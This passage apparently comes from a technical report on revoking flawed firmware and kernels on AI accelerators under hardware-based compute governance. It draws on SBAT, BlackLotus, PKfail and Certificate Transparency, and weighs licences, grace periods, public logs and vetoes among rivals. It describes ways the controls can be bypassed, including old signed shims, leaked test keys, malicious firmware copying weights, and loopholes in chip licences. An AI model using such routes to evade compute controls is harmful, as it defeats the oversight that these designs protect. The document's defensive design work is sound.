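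If a company merges the generation 4 fix wrongly, it releases a corrected build with a second, product-specific number. Only the company's own minimum goes up, so other companies don't have to release anything. When GRUB reaches generation 5, the general rule blocks the faulty build, so the PC can drop the company's entry.

Raising an SBAT minimum can stop systems that people still use from booting. *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* (Burmashev, 2024) reports that vendors' updates in 2024 caused failures on computers with two operating systems. SBAT also depends on shim to enforce the minimum, and versions of shim before 15.3 don't support SBAT.

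An attacker can therefore bring along an old shim. The security company ESET found 11 forgotten ones, all of version 0.9 or earlier, that still carried valid Microsoft signatures. Microsoft blocked them by hash on 9 June 2026, 113 days after ESET reported them on 16 February and later than the planned date in May. In some of these shims, the revocation check and the signature check read the signature's length from different places in the file, so an attacker could make the revocation check examine the wrong data. The developers had fixed the fault about ten years earlier, but nobody had withdrawn the old binaries.

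### The slow withdrawal of Windows boot managers

Microsoft has had a similar problem with BlackLotus, malware that loads before Windows and gets past Secure Boot by using old boot managers that Microsoft had signed. *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) gives Microsoft's timetable for blocking these boot managers, which began on 9 May 2023. Microsoft first tried to list the vulnerable files, but in April 2024 it decided that withdrawing trust from the 2011 certificate that had signed them all was more reliable.

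The order of the steps matters:

1. The PC adds Microsoft's 2023 certificate to its allow list.
2. Windows installs a boot manager signed under the new certificate.
3. The PC puts the 2011 certificate on its deny list.
4. The firmware stores a minimum version number for the boot manager, so that an attacker can't install an earlier one signed under the new certificate.

A PC that took the third step before the second would not start, so Microsoft linked the steps to prevent this. Even when the steps are taken in order, the change breaks recovery drives that use the old boot manager. Some HP computers need new firmware first, and some virtual machines failed to start after the change. An owner who keeps Secure Boot on can't undo it, even by reformatting the disk. Microsoft advises organisations to test one device of each type before going further.

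As of late August 2026, more than three years after the first update, Microsoft had not given a date for the last phase, which will make the withdrawal compulsory. Its caution is understandable, since a mistake could leave a great many computers unable to start, but owners who haven't acted are still exposed. An approval body responsible for fewer types of device could probably move much faster.

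### Expired certificates and leaked test keys

The 2011 certificates were due to expire in 2026 in any case. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Secure Boot Certificate Expiration 2026* gives 24 June for the certificate that authorizes changes to the allow and deny lists, 27 June for the one that signs other companies' boot software, and 19 October for the one that signs Windows itself.

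PCs ignore certificate expiry dates when they check old software, so ESET's 11 shims would have kept working after June if Microsoft hadn't added them to its deny list. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the 2023 certificates still starts and gets ordinary updates, but can't receive new boot fixes or deny-list entries. It therefore keeps accepting old code that is later found to be dangerous.

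An accelerator could end up in the same state if the key that signs its revocations expired before a replacement arrived, so it should always hold a second key that expires later. The update channel's certificate can also expire. According to WindowsForum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026), PCs that update directly from Microsoft need certain patches by 17 May or 19 June 2027, or they may lose access to Windows Update. An accelerator that spends a year in a warehouse could miss such a deadline, so its owner would need a way to load the new certificate by hand.

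Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* puts the platform key, which the manufacturer usually owns, at the top of the PC's key hierarchy. Below it are the key exchange keys, whose holders can change both the allow list and the deny list. In its PKfail finding, disclosed in July 2024, the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of PC and server models had shipped with a test platform key from a firmware supplier, although the key's name included the words "DO NOT TRUST". The secret half of the key had leaked, and an attacker who controlled one of these machines could use it to install a new key exchange key, approve malware and delete entries from the deny list.

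A deny list could not fix this, because anyone with the leaked key could change the list. Each manufacturer had to replace the key through a firmware update, and models out of support may never get one. For accelerators, the approvers' factory check on a sample of key lists would also catch a test key.

### Accelerators that are offline or busy

A cluster with no internet connection can still receive revocations. Petrie and Aarne propose a periodic licence that states a minimum firmware version, and they point out that it can reach the chip by any route. They suggest using a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, to let licences in without letting model weights out.

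The length of the licence limits how long an owner can ignore a revocation. With a three-month licence, a cluster can run flawed firmware for almost three months after everyone else has stopped. Shorter licences shorten that period but require more deliveries, which creates more chances for a late one to stop the cluster. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a chip that counts processor cycles instead of using a real clock gives its owner a loophole, because the licence doesn't run down while the chip is idle.

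If accelerators check a kernel only when they load it, one that loses its approval during a long training run keeps working until the next restart. Accelerators could instead recheck their loaded kernels whenever a new list of approved kernels arrives, which takes little time for a few hundred. They could then give the owner a deadline for replacing any that are no longer on the list.

Planned restarts are fairly cheap. If each restart wastes an hour on the cluster of 10,000 accelerators that costs $20,000 an hour, restarting once a week during a 90-day run would cost about $260,000, or 0.6% of the run's $43 million. An approval body could therefore collect minor revocations into a weekly batch. A corrected kernel may round its results differently, so the laboratory would want to test it on a saved copy of the model before switching. Renewing an expiring approval needn't interrupt a run,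 because the binary stays the same and only the signed list changes.

Old firmware has to stay blocked for as long as the chip lasts. This requires a signature check that the host can't bypass, which some chips lack. Hasan explains that the host's driver loads the firmware for Arm's Mali GPUs without such a check. In an attack called MOLE, an intruder who controlled the driver installed malicious firmware and copied protected data at more than 40 megabytes a second. Hasan's proposed signature and version checks took 1.34 milliseconds, but this was measured only in an emulation.

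Blocking old firmware also makes a bad update harder to reverse, because the chip refuses the previous release. Vendors can reduce the problem by keeping a security number separate from the ordinary version number and raising it only for serious flaws, as SBAT does. If a new release is faulty, the vendor can also add the security fix to the previous release and reissue it under the higher security number.

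### A flaw in one widely used library kernel

Suppose researchers find a memory error in a vendor's open-source attention template. The vendor has compiled the template into 240 binaries, as in the earlier example, and ten laboratories have each compiled another 50 versions, so 740 binaries are unsafe. Assume that the vendor and the laboratories compile each kernel into its own binary and sign each binary separately.

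To correct the code, someone reviews one change to one template. A single processor core can then rebuild all 740 binaries in 37 minutes, at three seconds each, and a Honeycomb-style memory check on all of them takes about 22 seconds. Finding every old binary and making sure that accelerators refuse to run it is harder, and how hard depends on how the kernels were approved.

| | Hash allowlist | Toolchain signing | Delegated signing |
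|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the 740 binaries | The approval body, if it recorded their source | The build service, from its records | The vendor and ten laboratories |
| What blocks them | Dropping 740 hashes | One higher minimum number, or 740 deny-list entries | 740 deny-list entries, or an honest version label |
| What replaces them | 740 new entries | 740 new builds | 740 new signatures from 11 holders |
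| Crudest remedy | Dropping whole files | Replacing the service's key | Withdrawing 11 certificates |

Under a hash allowlist, accelerators stop running the old binaries as soon as they receive a new list that omits them. The 740 replacements are less than half of a normal day's submissions. But a hash doesn't show what a file contains, so the approval body can identify the binaries to withdraw only if it recorded the source behind each approval. If it approved whole cubins, removing one could also block dozens of sound kernels.

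Toolchain signing makes the search easier, because the build service recorded the source of everything it signed. The service could write an SBAT-style component name and number into each binary, and raising the minimum number for that component would then block all 740. A fused kernel would need a label for each template it contains. Without labels, the approval body would need a deny list, which could grow with every flaw. The accelerator needn't store the whole list, though. If the entries are sorted in a Merkle tree, the host can prove that a hash is absent by showing the two adjacent entries it would fall between.

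If the fault were in the compiler, every kernel it had built might be unsafe. Rebuilding all 60,000 approved kernels, 50 at a time, would take about an hour. The service could then change its key and revoke the old signatures. The laboratories would need much longer to test the new kernels.

Delegated signing depends most on the people who may have a reason not to cooperate. A laboratory's log contains only salted hashes, so an outsider can't tell which entries include the faulty template. A laboratory that wanted to keep the old kernel could leave it off its report or give it a higher number. Withdrawing the laboratory's certificate would stop the kernel, but also everything else the laboratory had signed. This weakness matters little when a laboratory is defending its own weights.

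### Public logs of approvals

ESET could not say how many dangerous old shims remain. Since 2017 the shim-review repository has documented every approved shim, but nobody has a complete record of the earlier ones. An approval body could avoid this gap by recording every approval in an append-only public log.

Accelerators would refuse to run any binary without proof that it is in the log, as with the log proposed for delegated signing. The log is a Merkle tree whose root the operator regularly signs. A second kind of proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so the operator can't delete or change one without being detected.

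Websites already depend on such logs. After attackers used the Dutch company DigiNotar to issue false certificates in 2011, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. In 2015 Google used it to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

A vendor could similarly watch the log for kernels approved under its name that it never submitted, which would reveal a stolen key or a clerical mistake. Under a treaty, the log would also expose secret approvals. Petrie and Aarne note that proving someone signed an update is easy, but proving they did not would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the key. If accelerators accept only logged approvals, a missing entry is good evidence that no one approved the update.

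A dishonest operator could still show one log to the public and another to a cut-off cluster. To prevent this, accelerators could accept a root only if several independent witnesses have signed it, and the witnesses would refuse to sign two conflicting versions. People also need to read the log, and from salted entries they can learn that an approval exists but not what the code does.

### Stopping a rival's chips

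Whoever can revoke dangerous code or refuse to renew a licence can also stop a competitor's work. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous case where a state finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to renew everyone else's licences. An allowlist lets a majority do something similar by removing only the kernels that one laboratory uses.

They discuss several protections, each of which makes the controls weaker in some way:

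- **One licence from any of several states.** All of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. But each state could keep its own chips running after the others had found a violation.
- **Irrevocable permission for certain work.** Small clusters, or models already judged safe, could always run. If someone later found one of those models dangerous, nobody could stop it.
- **A fallback mode.** A chip whose firmware expires would continue under stricter built-in rules, perhaps at reduced speed. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation, and Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build at first.
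- **Separate treatment for research chips.** A veto could stop chips used for AI research while those running finished models continued. The chip would have to tell the two uses apart, which is difficult when they share the same matrix multiplication.

If revoking a kernel requires four of five signers to agree, no single rival can stop a laboratory's chips, but any two signers can block the revocation of a dangerous kernel. A laboratory guarding its own weights should let one security officer revoke a kernel immediately, because a mistaken revocation would at worst lose some work.

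A grace period gives an owner time to object, test a replacement or reach a convenient point in a training run, but it gives an attacker the same time. At MOLE's rate of 40 megabytes a second, an intruder could copy a terabyte in about seven hours, so withdrawing approval with a two-week grace period would be useless against a flaw that leaks weights. The same grace period would do little harm if the kernel only produces wrong results on rare inputs.

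An agreement between rivals could combine the two by letting any one signer suspend a kernel for, say, 72 hours. The suspension would then lapse unless a majority confirmed it. Each signer would get only a few suspensions a year, and each would appear in the public log with a reason. A hostile signer could still interrupt a rival's training run for three days, which would cost the cluster in the example $1.44 million if it had no substitute kernel. The owner would be more likely to have a substitute if signers could suspend only individual kernels, never whole certificates or firmware versions.
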